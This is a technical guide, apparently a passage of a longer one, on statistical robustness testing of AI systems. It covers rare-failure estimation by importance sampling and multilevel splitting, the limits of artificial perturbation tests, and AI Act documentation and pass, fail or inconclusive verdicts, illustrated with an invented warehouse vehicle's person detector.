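In the same study, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3 Haiku gave noticeably different programs for an unaltered instruction, even at temperature zero. Testers should therefore run the original input twice as a control. If 3% of answers change between identical runs and 5% change after rewording, the rewording accounts for only about 2 percentage points.

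### Do random word changes preserve the right answer?

Every invariance test assumes that the change leaves the right answer as it was. This assumption can easily fail in AESIA's false-report test, in which the tester replaces 5% of the words at random with words from a general Spanish vocabulary. The guide's procedure does not include a check on whether the altered report still belongs in the same category.

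Suppose a tester replaces ten words in a 200-word report. If four of the report's words are decisive, such as a "not", a time or a place, about 19% of the altered reports will lose at least one of them. The new text may describe an event that never happened and that nobody has investigated. Its correct category is then unknown, and the system may be right to change its answer.

Changing a single word can change a question's meaning. One of CheckList's tests measures whether a model can tell two questions apart when one says "before" and the other "after", such as eating before or after 10 pm. Of the two research models that Ribeiro and colleagues tested, one wrongly treated 98.0% of such pairs as duplicates and the other 34.4%. A system that ignores such words would do well in AESIA's test for the wrong reason.

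The tester can fix the procedure by having people read the altered reports without seeing the originals or the system's answers. Suppose the system changes its answer on 50 of 1,000 altered reports, or 5%. Readers find the right category doubtful in 190 of the 1,000, including 35 of those 50. The system changes its answer on 15 of the other 810, or 1.9%. The tester should report both percentages, because the 190 may include difficult cases.

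It is also safer to change only words that do not affect the meaning, as Ribeiro and colleagues did when they replaced neutral words with other neutral words. AESIA considers classifying a true report as false especially serious, so the tester should count that error separately. If 12 of the 15 failures are true reports that the system now classifies as false, and half of the 810 reports are true, the failure rate for true reports is about 3%.

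### Do artificial perturbations predict natural failures?

A system may pass every artificial test and still fail in real weather. The strongest evidence for this objection comes from Taori and colleagues, who tested 204 image classifiers in 213 conditions. These included artificial noise and weather, as well as unmodified images from new photo collections and videos. Classifiers that were more robust to the artificial changes were often little or no more robust to the natural ones.

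Effective robustness measures a model's robustness separately from its general accuracy. One study used 78 standard models to estimate the accuracy a model should have on new photographs, given its accuracy on the usual ones. A model's effective robustness is the amount by which it exceeds that estimate. For example, if models with 80% accuracy on the usual photographs typically score 68% on the new ones, a model with the same 80% accuracy that scores 70% has an effective robustness of 2 percentage points. Training on larger and more varied data sometimes improved effective robustness on natural changes, though most techniques intended to improve robustness did not.

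Agnihotri and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about artificial tests, using models that label every pixel of a street scene. They compared each model's performance on 15 artificial corruptions with its performance on real photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. The overall correlation was 0.759, which they consider strong enough for artificial tests to be a reliable substitute for real photographs. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) reports the same kind of comparison and argues that researchers do not need to collect photographs of bad weather.

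The results for individual conditions support a narrower conclusion. The correlation between performance on artificial and real images was 0.867 for snow but only 0.349 for fog, and 0.270 between artificial brightness changes and real night scenes. Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better (0.680) than artificial fog did. These correlations also measure performance itself rather than the drop in performance. A generally better model tends to do better on both kinds of image, an effect that Taori and colleagues removed.

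The choice of corruptions also affects the overall result. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) points out that robustness to one corruption may be correlated with robustness to another, so a benchmark containing both partly counts the same ability twice. Four of ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions are kinds of blur, which may give blur too much weight in the average.

Neither side's evidence settles the matter for the vehicle. Most of the natural changes that Taori and colleagues studied were new collections of photographs rather than bad weather. Agnihotri and colleagues had real rain but no artificial rain to compare it with, and their weakest result was for darkness, which is part of corner case A. Even a high correlation would show only that models that do better in one test tend to do better in the other, whereas the manufacturer has to know whether the detector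 misses fewer than 1% of people.

Artificial changes are therefore most useful for comparing versions of the detector and finding where performance begins to fall. The manufacturer can then check the curve against real conditions near the critical point. If the detector misses 0.4% of people with 4% artificial dirt on the lens but 2% with the same amount of real dirt, the artificial dirt is too mild, and the manufacturer cannot claim that the detector tolerates 4% dirt.

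## Estimating very rare failures

A limit of 1% is practical to test because 299 independent scenes without a miss are enough. Some failures have to be much rarer. Suppose the manufacturer of the invented vehicle sets a separate limit of one miss per million people 2 to 5 m away on dry days, because someone that close has almost no time to step aside. The figures in this example are invented.

### The cost of direct sampling

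The obvious method is direct sampling, in which the tester draws scenes as often as they occur in use and counts the misses. If the true failure rate is p and the tester runs n independent scenes, the relative standard error of the measured rate is about

1 / √(n × p).

Estimating a failure probability p with a relative error of 10% takes about 100 failures. Since n scenes produce n × p failures on average, a probability of one in a million requires about 100 million scenes. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives the general rule that estimating a probability of 10^−r takes 10^(r+2) samples. A simulator that renders ten scenes a second would need 116 days to render 100 million, and the manufacturer would have to start again after every change to the detector.

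Showing only that the failure rate is below the limit takes fewer scenes. About 3 million scenes without a miss give 95% confidence, but a detector with half the permitted failure rate would usually miss at least once in that many scenes and fail the test.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling reduces the number of scenes by drawing the dangerous ones more often and then correcting for it:

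1. Describe how often each scene x occurs in use. Call this density p(x).
2. Choose a second density, q(x), that favours scenes where the detector is likely to fail.
3. Draw N scenes from q and run the detector on each.
4. Give every failure the weight w(x) = p(x) / q(x), so that a scene drawn 500 times too often counts for 1/500.
5. Add up the weights and divide by N.

As a formula, the estimated failure rate is

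(1/N) × Σ (from i = 1 to N) f(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ),

where f is 1 if the detector fails and 0 if it does not. The correction works because drawing a scene with density q and multiplying by p/q gives it the same influence on average as drawing it with density p.

Suppose low sun shines into the lens in 0.1% of these encounters, and the detector then misses one person in 1,000. It misses no one in other light, so the true rate is 0.1% × 0.1%, or one in a million. The tester draws 200,000 scenes, half of them with low sun. Each miss in low sun has a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002. With about 100 such misses, the estimate is 100 × 0.002 / 200,000, which is again one in a million. The relative error is 10%, as with direct sampling, but the tester runs 500 times fewer scenes.

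Sampling within corner cases and weighting the results by frequency is a simple version of this method. In the general version, q can vary gradually with every attribute. The best q would produce only failures, in proportion to how often each occurs in use, but specifying it exactly requires knowing the failure probability that the tester is trying to estimate. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) uses a surrogate, a fast model that predicts the results of a slow simulation, to help choose q.

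### When the sampling distribution misses a failure region

Suppose the detector has a second weakness that nobody knows about. In 0.2% of encounters, a worker in white overalls stands in front of a white container, and the detector misses one such worker in 500. This adds four misses in a million, so the true rate is five in a million.

The tester's 200,000 scenes include about 200 with white overalls, in which the detector misses 0.4 people on average. The chance that it misses none of them is 67%. In that case the tester again reports about one in a million with a relative error of 10%, which looks precise but is five times too low. If the detector does miss one of these workers, that miss has a weight of about 2, a thousand times the weight of a miss in low sun, and the estimate jumps to about eleven in a million. The method is right on average, but a single test usually gives an estimate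 that is far too low and occasionally one that is far too high. A tester who drew only low-sun scenes would not find the weakness with white overalls, however many scenes they ran.

Choosing q is also difficult when the tester knows there are several failure regions. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) gives an example with two regions, where a sampling distribution places many samples in the unlikely area between them. Neural networks can have far more than two. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) added random noise to a handwritten digit and looked for the most likely failures in each part of the failure region. It found a "huge" number of them, although the network had only two layers of 20 neurons.

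Images cause a further problem because they have so many pixels. If the tester changes the noise in 1,000 pixels independently, the weight of an image is the product of 1,000 ratios. Even if each ratio is only 1.01, the product is about 21,000, so a few images can dominate the estimate. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) uses multilevel splitting instead, because importance sampling works poorly in many dimensions.

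### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting approaches a rare failure through a series of more common events. It needs a score that shows how close each scene is to failure. For the vehicle, this can be the detector's own score, since the vehicle fails to slow down when that score is below 0.50. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw N scenes as they occur in use and run the detector on them.
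2. Keep the 10% with the lowest scores. The highest score among them becomes the first level.
3. Copy the kept scenes at random until there are N again.
4. Move each copy by a Markov chain, a series of random steps that each depend only on the current scene. A step might shift the person by 10 cm or turn the sun by one degree. The program rejects any step that takes the score back above the level, and it accepts steps towards less common scenes less often. This keeps the scenes representative of all those beyond the level.
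5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the level reaches 0.50, then record the share of scenes that fail.
6. Multiply the shares from all the levels.

| Level | Detector's score (invented) | Share that reaches it | Probability so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.96 | 0.1 | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | Below 0.91 | 0.1 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | Below 0.84 | 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | Below 0.75 | 0.1 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 5 | Below 0.64 | 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 |
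| 6 | Below 0.50 | 0.1 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

If all the samples were independent, each level would contribute a relative variance of (1 − 0.1) / (0.1 × N), or 9/N, and the six levels together would contribute 54/N. A relative error of 10% means a relative variance of 0.01, so N would have to be 5,400. The total would be 32,400 scenes, compared with 100 million for direct sampling.

The chain steps account for most of the detector runs, because the detector has to run after every step. With 1,000 steps per scene, as in Webb and colleagues' main experiment, moving 5,400 scenes five times takes 27 million runs, about a quarter of the number direct sampling needs. The advantage grows as failures become rarer. For a failure rate of one in a billion, the same calculation gives about 65 million runs, compared with 100 billion for direct sampling.

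Some simulations, such as a drive through the yard, unfold over time. For these, the program can save the state of a run when the run crosses a level and start several new runs from that point, as *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) does for networks.

Splitting can also miss a failure region, particularly if the score barely changes before a failure. The first 5,400 scenes include about 11 with white overalls. If the detector scores the workers in these scenes at 0.97 until their outline disappears, the algorithm discards these scenes at the first level. The remaining low-sun scenes would then need to acquire both white overalls and a white container through small random steps. They may never do so, in which case the estimate is again too low.

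### The experiments behind the draft standard

Webb and colleagues applied splitting to a small neural network that predicts from six inputs whether two cars will collide. Formal methods had already shown that 172 of 500 claims about the network had counterexamples and the other 328 had none. Splitting, with 10,000 samples per level, found a counterexample to each of the 172. Direct sampling, with 10 billion samples per claim, found none for the eight claims whose counterexamples were rarest. A typical run took about 3 seconds with splitting and about 3 minutes with direct sampling.

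They also tested image classifiers, the largest with about 2 million parameters, by adding random noise to single images. Where failures were common enough for direct sampling, its estimates agreed with those from splitting. Images with more pixels needed more chain steps for the same accuracy. Training a digit classifier to resist noise made it more robust to noise of up to 0.2 of the brightness range, but splitting revealed that its robustness to noise of up to 0.3 began to fall after about 20 rounds of training.

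The second study, *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021), turned splitting into a pass-or-fail test. The test can work with only two samples. At each step it discards the sample further from failure and replaces it with a moved copy of the other. If neither has failed after a set number of steps, the network passes. The number of steps depends on the permitted failure probability and the accepted chance of a false pass. It is 64 when these are one in 10 billion and 1%, respectively. At about 50 chain moves per step, the test takes about 3,200 runs of the network, whereas direct sampling would need about 46 billion runs without a failure.

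The 1% guarantee assumes that the chain moves produce independent samples. Tit and colleagues prove that the results approach this ideal exponentially fast as the number of moves grows, but a tester has to choose a finite number. They compared their test with ERAN, a formal verifier, on 225 claims about networks that help aircraft avoid collisions. The two agreed on 210 claims, ERAN could not decide six, and in the other nine the statistical test passed networks that ERAN did not.

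Tit and colleagues say these nine false passes occurred because their permitted failure probability of 10^−50 was not low enough. Another possible explanation is that two samples with 40 moves per step never reached the failures. Ten repeat runs gave the same decisions, so agreement between repeats does not prove that splitting has found every failure region.

The method scaled to larger networks. On 100 photographs from ImageNet, it needed an average of 1,037 to 1,537 runs per photograph to test for a failure probability of 10^−15. A follow-up by Tit, Furon and Rousset, *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation*, also uses the network's gradients, which show how its output responds to small input changes.

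ISO/IEC describes such statistical approaches as "not sound", meaning they cannot guarantee the absence of failures, although they can find counterexamples. Most of these experiments also add random noise to one image at a time, but the vehicle's manufacturer needs an estimate for all the scenes in a yard, which depends on a much more complicated input distribution.

### Newer work on vehicles and drones

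*Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, by the assurance company DNV, describes a three-stage procedure for testing AI that controls machines in the physical world. The tester finds the region where failures are likely, samples it more heavily, and then calculates an upper bound on the failure rate. The account is based on *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) by Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, one of whom works for DNV.

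Dietrich and colleagues start with conditions that a simplified model considers safe and test them in a more realistic simulation. In one example, a car follows another, and the simplified model assumes that it can brake at 8 m/s², while the simulation allows only 3 m/s². A Gaussian process, a statistical model that also estimates its own uncertainty, chooses new simulations near the line between safe and unsafe conditions. The tester then draws a share α of the samples from the suspected failure region and the rest from the distribution of conditions in use. This "defensive mixture" keeps every sample's weight at or below 1/(1 − α).

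The Clopper-Pearson bound does not apply to weighted results, so the paper derives another one:

Z + √(2V × ln(2/β) / N) + 7 × ln(2/β) / (3 × (N − 1) × (1 − α)),

where Z is the weighted failure rate, V is the variance of the weighted results, and β is the accepted chance that the bound is too low.

A simulated drone that had to stay within a range of heights had a true failure rate of about 1.37%. With a million simulations and β set to one in a million, the new bound was 1.38%, while an ordinary binomial bound was 1.43%. The suspected failure region did not contain all the failures, so the samples drawn as in normal use were necessary.

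However, failure rates of about 1% are far above one in a million. At 95% confidence, the last term of the bound alone stays above one in a million until N reaches about 8.6 million, even when α is close to zero. Direct sampling can bound the failure rate at one in a million with the same confidence using 3 million scenes, if none of them fails. The paper's results therefore do not show that its bound saves simulations at the vehicle's limit.

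Other recent work searches for rare failures without estimating their rate. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. In the simulation, a car cuts in front of the truck while random errors distort the truck's estimate of the car's position. The three methods gave very different results:

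| Method | Runs | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | 2,000 | 0% |
| Adaptive stress testing, which rewards a program for finding likely errors that cause a collision | 300 | 94.6% |
| Diffusion-based sampling, which repeatedly trains a generative model on the most dangerous errors | 300 | 3.1% |

The last two percentages describe the searches, not how often the truck would crash in use. The 2,000 direct runs show only that the crash rate under the assumed errors is below about 0.15%, at 95% confidence. Adaptive stress testing found far more collisions, but it tended to settle on a single pattern of errors, and those errors were much less likely to occur. The diffusion method found nine collisions from a wider range of errors. In four of these, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the car, and Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner.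 A tester could use such failures to design a sampling distribution, but only a varied set would help avoid the white-overalls problem.

*From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of how companies test automated driving, discusses subset simulation, an engineering name for splitting. Practitioners said they already used similar techniques, and named scenarios with many variables as a key limitation.

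### The smallest change that alters an output

Extreme value theory describes how the largest values in a sample behave. Under fairly general conditions, maxima follow one of three types of curve, so a statistician can fit a curve to the largest values observed and extrapolate beyond them. ISO/IEC's draft cites a method that uses this theory to estimate the smallest change that would alter a network's decision. Applied to the vehicle, with invented figures, the method would work like this:

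1. Calculate the margin. If the detector gives an image a score of 0.80, the margin above the threshold is 0.30.
2. Measure how steeply the score changes at 1,000 random points near the image, and record the steepest slope.
3. Repeat this 100 times and fit an extreme value curve to the 100 results. The upper end of the curve estimates the steepest slope anywhere nearby.
4. Divide the margin by this slope. If the score can fall by at most 0.02 for each unit of change to the image, the smallest change that makes the detector miss the person is at least 15 units.

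The estimate can be wrong if the steepest slope lies in a narrow area that none of the 100,000 points reached. If the true maximum slope is 0.10, a change of 3 units may be enough. Webb and colleagues note that an earlier measure of this kind was often demonstrably wrong, because the minimum it gave was higher than a known upper limit on the smallest change. Even a correct minimum is little help in estimating how common such changes are.

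The draft lists this method among its separability metrics, which are based on a link between how well separated the data is and how robust the model is. It also describes a curvature measure, which assumes that the data lies on a smooth surface within the much larger space of possible inputs and that a robust network maps this surface to a simple output surface with little curvature.

The draft restricts both measures to comparing models, which makes sense because neither a distance of 15 units nor a low curvature can be converted into a number of people missed. A detector that gives every image the same low score would do well on both measures and on the draft's entropy measure, which treats confident outputs as a sign of robustness.

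### Forecasting rare outputs of language models

Extreme value theory can also forecast failures that are too rare to appear in a small test. A language model can respond differently to the same prompt, so each prompt has its own probability of producing a harmful response. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) measures this probability for each test prompt and extrapolates from the ten highest values. It finds that the negative logarithm of the highest probability tends to follow a power law in the number of prompts.

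Suppose the vehicle's language-model assistant misunderstands the riskiest of 100 orders once in 10,000 attempts, and the riskiest of 1,000 orders once in 1,000 attempts. The negative natural logarithm of the failure probability falls from 9.2 to 6.9, or to 0.75 times its earlier value. If it falls by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in the number of orders, it reaches 5.2 for 10,000 orders and 3.9 for 100,000. The assistant would then misunderstand the riskiest of 100,000 orders about 2% of the time, although the tester had tried only 1,000 orders.

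Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts was too low 72% of the time. The forecasts are accurate enough for an early warning but not for checking a limit of one in a million. The method also assumes that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts in use. Because each forecast relies on only ten values, it can change considerably with a different test set.

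### What the estimates depend on

All estimates of very rare failures depend on the assumed input distribution. If low sun occurs in 0.3% of encounters instead of the assumed 0.1%, there will be three times as many low-sun failures as estimated, and running more scenes will not correct the error. Errors in the tail of a distribution can matter even more. Suppose the detector fails whenever normally distributed sensor noise exceeds a threshold of 4.75 standard deviations, which happens about once in a million times. If the true standard deviation is 10% larger than assumed, the noise exceeds the same threshold almost eight times in a million.

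The simulator has to reproduce rare failures as well as common ones, which is hard to check because there are few real examples of the rare ones. Splitting also needs a score that leads towards every important type of failure. DNV explicitly describes its bound as conditional on the first two assumptions.

An assessor can test the method on an easier problem. If the manufacturer estimates a failure rate of one in 1,000 by splitting, 100,000 direct simulations can check it to within 10%. The assessor can also ask for repeat estimates with different starting scenes, scores or sampling distributions. If one estimate is one in a million and another is five in a million, at least one of the runs has probably missed something. These checks can't detect an error in the simulator or the input distribution, because every estimate shares it.

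### Formal proof

A formal proof needs no input distribution because it covers every input in its region, however unlikely. In Part 2 of the robustness series, ISO (2023) lists three possible outcomes of a proof attempt: a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. Most proofs cover only changes to one image, because a proof for the whole domain needs a mathematical description of all valid inputs, and nobody has one for people in industrial yards. Proofs also scale less well than sampling. In Tit and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits, a fast formal method certified only 22% of cases at the highest noise level, while splitting passed 85%. The true share of robust cases lies between the two if splitting found the failures it was looking for, because the formal method fails to certify some robust cases and splitting can pass some that aren't robust. In *Robustness of Neural Networks*,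 Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019) propose combining the approaches in an algorithm that first uses formal analysis to mark out a region containing every violation, then uses importance sampling to estimate how likely a violation is within it.

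## Documenting the results and deciding on conformity

A failure rate or an estimate from splitting is useful in a conformity assessment only if someone outside the test team can trace how the team obtained it. The AI Act therefore requires providers of high-risk systems to record their tests in the technical documentation and to tell customers about the systems' robustness in the instructions for use.

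### What the provider must write down

Annex IV of the Act lists the contents of the technical documentation, which authorities and notified bodies read. The provider must describe its validation and testing procedures, the main characteristics of the data, and the metrics for accuracy and robustness. It must also include test logs and "all test reports dated and signed by the responsible persons". This helps assessors, because a provider that ran five tests cannot file only the last report. The provider must complete the documentation before selling the system, keep it up to date, and retain it for ten years after the system goes on the market.

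The instructions for use are for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Article 15 mentions only accuracy levels in these instructions, but Article 13 also requires the provider to state the level of robustness against which it tested the system and which the deployer can expect. The provider must also state any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect that level. The manufacturer of the invented vehicle could write that its detector misses fewer than 1% of people in corner case A, at 95% confidence, provided the lens is clean. If the vehicle counts as machinery, the corresponding duties will come from machinery law.

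AESIA's guide, which is not legally binding, recommends more detailed documentation that states the minimum acceptable value of each robustness metric, the permitted ranges of inputs and adjustable parameters, and the response times the system needs to stay robust. It also recommends a way to notify a human operator, interrupt the system, or both when the provider cannot guarantee the minimum values. If nobody responds within a safe time, the system should be able to shut itself down.

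The vehicle has very little time to respond safely. At 3 m/s, it reaches a person 22 m away in about seven seconds, so alerting an operator is too slow on its own. The vehicle should slow down first and then send the alert.

### A complete record for corner case A

The following record is invented. The sample size comes from the exact binomial test, and the 1% limit comes from the number of injuries the manufacturer considers tolerable.

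| Field | Entry | What an assessor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Domain and case | Domain: 10 to 100,000 lux, 2 to 25 m, rain of 0 to 10 mm/h. Corner case A: under 20 lux, over 20 m, rain above 8 mm/h | Whether every test scene belongs to the case, and whether the instructions for use give the same limits |
| System version | Detector 4.2, threshold 0.50, running on the vehicle's own chip; checksum of the model file | Whether the manufacturer sells the version it tested |
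| Data source and sampling | Video from 628 customers' yards, one encounter from each. Yards with more encounters in corner case A had a proportionally higher chance of selection. Position tags show where people stood. None of the yards supplied training data | Whether the scenes are independent, representative and new to the detector |
| Minimum level and reason | At most 1% of people missed, derived from tolerable harm; set on 3 March | Whether the reasoning holds, and whether the level came before the results |
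| Planned test | 628 independent scenes, at most 2 misses, 95% confidence; plan signed on 10 March | Whether the pass rule matches the minimum level, and whether anyone changed it later |
| Result | 2 misses on 14 April; measured rate 0.32%, upper bound 0.999% | Whether the calculation is right |
| Exclusions | 5 scenes in which the light meter showed 20 lux or more. Someone who had not seen the detector's output removed them, and the tester took the next 5 on the random list | Whether the exclusions removed any misses |
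| Deviations | One yard's rain gauge failed, so the tester used the nearest weather station's figure of 9 mm/h | Whether the departure from the plan could change the verdict |
| Earlier attempts | None | Whether the test logs agree |
| Verdict | Pass, for corner case A only | Whether it follows from the pass rule |
| Remaining risk | Up to 0.5 missed slow-downs per vehicle a year. The pass does not cover sites where heavy rain falls mostly at night | Whether the restriction also appears in the instructions for use |
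| Signature | Name, role and date | Who is responsible for the record |

The exclusions and deviations deserve close attention because this test leaves no margin. If one excluded scene really belonged to corner case A and the detector missed the person in it, there would be 3 misses in 629 scenes, the upper bound would be about 1.2%, and the detector would not pass. If the rain was only 7 mm/h in the yard where the rain gauge failed, that scene does not count, which leaves 2 misses in 627 scenes and an upper bound of 1.0007%, just over the limit. The assessor would then have to ask the tester to run the next scene on the random list.

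The restriction under remaining risk applies because the permitted miss rate is only 0.5% at sites where heavy rain falls mostly at night, and an upper bound of 0.999% does not show that the detector meets that limit. A customer at such a site could not learn this from a record that gave only the verdict.

### How an assessor checks the record

*Towards the Assessment of Trustworthy AI* (Anisetti, Ardagna et al.) divides an assessment into four steps: defining its scope, selecting controls, collecting evidence and evaluating it. A control is a check on one aspect of the system, such as whether test data leaked into training. A narrow scope can leave out important controls. For example, the paper's catalogue links the control for confidence intervals to reliability but not to robustness, so an assessor who selected only robustness would have no control that requires the interval's upper bound.

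The assessor should review the plan first, ideally before the tester runs anything. The plan needs a minimum level, a sample size, a pass rule, and rules for excluding and replacing scenes. A date typed into a file proves little, so the manufacturer can send the plan's checksum to the assessor in advance. If anyone edits the plan later, the checksum will no longer match.

The assessor next checks whether the test data are independent of the training data. Schweighofer and colleagues give the example of a system for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays. The researchers randomly split 112,120 images of 30,805 patients into 80% for training and 20% for validation. The same patients appeared in both parts, and the model memorised features of individual patients. Later versions of the work kept each patient's images in the same part, and performance was worse. For the vehicle, the assessor can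 compare the lists of yards, search for near-identical frames, and check whether the developers could open the test videos.

An assessor can also look for features in the data that reveal the correct label. If all the training images with people came from one camera model and all the images without people came from another, the detector might learn to recognise the camera. Schweighofer and colleagues suggest training a model on one feature at a time, because very high accuracy from a single feature can be a sign of leakage.

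The assessor then repeats some or all of the test. If 5% of the recorded results were wrong, rerunning a random 60 of the 628 scenes would have about a 95% chance of revealing at least one error. But a single concealed miss is enough to change the verdict, and a sample of 60 would include it less than 10% of the time. With recorded video, the assessor should rerun all 628 scenes.

A complete rerun cannot reveal a biased selection of yards, so the assessor also needs new scenes drawn by the same rules. A sample of 100 scenes is too small to confirm a miss rate below 1%, because the upper bound on the rate is about 3% even if the detector misses no one. The sample can still provide evidence against the manufacturer's result, because a detector with a true miss rate of 1% would miss four or more people in 100 scenes only about 2% of the time.

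### Pass, fail and inconclusive

If the detector does not pass the statistical test, an assessor should record the result as either "fail" or "inconclusive", because a bad detector and a lack of evidence call for different responses. The result is a fail if the lower confidence bound, which is the lowest miss rate compatible with the results, is above 1%, since the test has then shown that the detector misses too many people. Otherwise, it is inconclusive.

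| Misses in 628 scenes | Measured rate | 95% lower bound | 95% upper bound | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.32% | 0.06% | 0.999% | Pass |
| 3 | 0.48% | 0.13% | 1.2% | Inconclusive |
| 11 | 1.75% | 0.99% | 2.9% | Inconclusive |
| 12 | 1.91% | 1.1% | 3.1% | Fail |

A result of 3 to 11 misses is inconclusive, and the best next step depends on where in that range it falls. A detector with a true miss rate of 0.2% has a 13% chance of missing 3 or more people, so after 3 misses it may be worth paying for a larger test. After 11, the manufacturer would do better to look for the cause. The manufacturer may not claim in either case that the detector meets the requirement in corner case A, and it can extend the test only if the original plan allowed for that.

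Doubtful data can also make a result inconclusive. If the assessor finds that 200 of the 628 yards also supplied training video, the 2 misses no longer support a pass. A failure would usually still be valid, since familiar scenes tend to make a detector look better than it is. Anisetti and colleagues allow only a positive or a negative decision, though they suggest using the evidence for a negative one to correct the system.

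### What to do after a failure

Suppose the detector misses 15 people in 628 scenes, or 2.4%. The manufacturer has several options, and each needs different new evidence.

| Remedy | New evidence | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the detector | A new sample for corner case A, and new tests of every other corner case and boundary | Improvement in one condition can make another worse |
| Narrow the domain to rain of at most 8 mm/h | Tests that the vehicle stops safely above the new limit, and a test of dark, distant scenes just below it | Customers cannot use the vehicle in heavy rain |
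| Add a safeguard, such as radar | A test of camera and radar together in corner case A | Both sensors may fail in the same scenes |
| Refuse approval | None | The manufacturer cannot sell the vehicle |

Retraining requires the most testing because neural networks can lose earlier abilities when they train on new data, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. A detector that has learned to find people in heavy rain may start missing them in bright sun, and earlier test results from sunny yards cannot rule this out. Retraining is also unlikely to help if the camera records no trace of the person.

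Narrowing the domain does not change the detector, so valid results from lighter rain still count. But the vehicle now needs a reliable rain sensor, and the hardest permitted conditions are now just below 8 mm/h, where the manufacturer may have tested very little. If the manufacturer chose 8 mm/h because the misses were above that value, it also needs to test new scenes to show that the pattern was not due to chance.

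The value of a safeguard depends on how often it fails at the same time as the system it backs up. If the camera misses 2.4% of people, the radar misses 10%, and their failures are independent, together they would miss 0.24%. But if heavy rain affects both, the radar might miss half of the people the camera misses, and together they would miss 1.2%, which is still over the limit. The manufacturer cannot determine which figure is right by testing the two sensors separately.

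Raising the limit to 3% is not a remedy, but the manufacturer may correct a mistake in the harm calculation, for example if weather records show that corner case A is only half as common as it assumed. It should then explain the correction, have someone outside the team check it, and run a new test against the new limit.

### How two German schemes grade evidence

Some schemes summarise evidence in grades. Hauschke and Hildebrandt (2022), in *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation*, set out one for the German electrical engineering association VDE, which published it as VDE SPEC 90012. It divides five values, including reliability, into criteria and then into questions called indicators. Each possible answer, or observable, corresponds to a grade between A, the best, and G. These four indicators for reliability are the most relevant to corner cases:

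| Indicator | Grade A | Grade C | Grade G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of development | Justified approach, metrics and test strategy; live testing across the domain and in foreseeable situations around it | The same justification, but possibly only virtual testing inside the domain | None of this |
| Robustness to changing environments and outliers | The system tracks changes in its surroundings and can adapt to them | Robust only in part of the domain | Not robust |
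| Monitoring in operation | Continuous monitoring and testing of everything the system may encounter | Regular monitoring and testing of key areas | None |
| Response to failures | Redundancy, fallback, alerts, fail-safe logging and secure failure | The same without fail-safe logging | None |

None of the four covers how often the system fails. Two manufacturers that carried out the same live tests could both receive an A for development quality, even if one manufacturer's detector missed 0.3% of people in corner case A and the other's missed 3%. The specification also leaves companies, users and public authorities to choose their own minimum requirements.

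The scheme's averaging can also hide a serious weakness. The grades A to G correspond to scores of 0 to 6, and the rounded average of the indicators gives the grade for a criterion. Suppose a product gets a G for robustness to changing environments and an A for the other seven indicators of robust design. The average is 6/8 = 0.75, which rounds to 1, a B. If the product gets an A for the other criterion, robustness in operation, the two criteria average 0.5, which also rounds up to a B for reliability as a whole. A G on a "negative anchor" indicator automatically gives the whole criterion a G, but robustness to changing environments is not a negative anchor.

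The scheme is stricter with products that contain several models or datasets, because the worst one determines the grade for an indicator. But it lets a company that builds a component into its product adopt the supplier's grade without a further check. This would be unwise for the vehicle, because a detector that the supplier tested in a car may perform differently on a camera mounted half a metre above the ground.

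MISSION KI, a German government initiative, produced a newer standard that draws on VDE SPEC 90012 and Fraunhofer's catalogue. VDE announced the standard and a digital testing portal in a press release, *Verifiable AI quality* (26 November 2025). The standard is voluntary and covers systems below the AI Act's high-risk level, so it could not replace a conformity assessment if the vehicle is high-risk.

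The standard starts with an analysis of protection needs, which the OECD's *MISSION KI* describes as typically high, moderate or low. It then grades the evidence from A to D. Reliability is always assessed, and each criterion must reach the minimum grade for its protection need, which is an A for a high need. Good transparency therefore cannot make up for poor reliability. This approach is clearly better than averaging across all criteria, but the OECD calls the result a plausibility check and notes that the standard does not quantify residual risk. A provider that uses the standard should therefore attach a test record with actual failure rates.

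The published descriptions give little idea of what a corner-case result looks like. The OECD's entry lists no use cases for the MISSION KI standard. Anisetti and colleagues illustrate their procedure with a system that outlines tumours in magnetic resonance images, but they report no measurements. In their example, one control succeeds if someone has compared the model with a baseline, regardless of the result. A record like the one above would also let readers see when a result is close to the limit and decide how much to rely on it.

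### When results expire

Schweighofer and colleagues point out that a statistical guarantee holds only for the exact model parameters the auditor tested, so any retraining ends it, even if the developers expect an improvement. Article 43 of the AI Act is more lenient. It requires a new conformity assessment only after a substantial modification, and for systems that continue to learn after sale, it exempts changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment. A provider may therefore have a valid assessment for a version whose failure rate nobody has measured.

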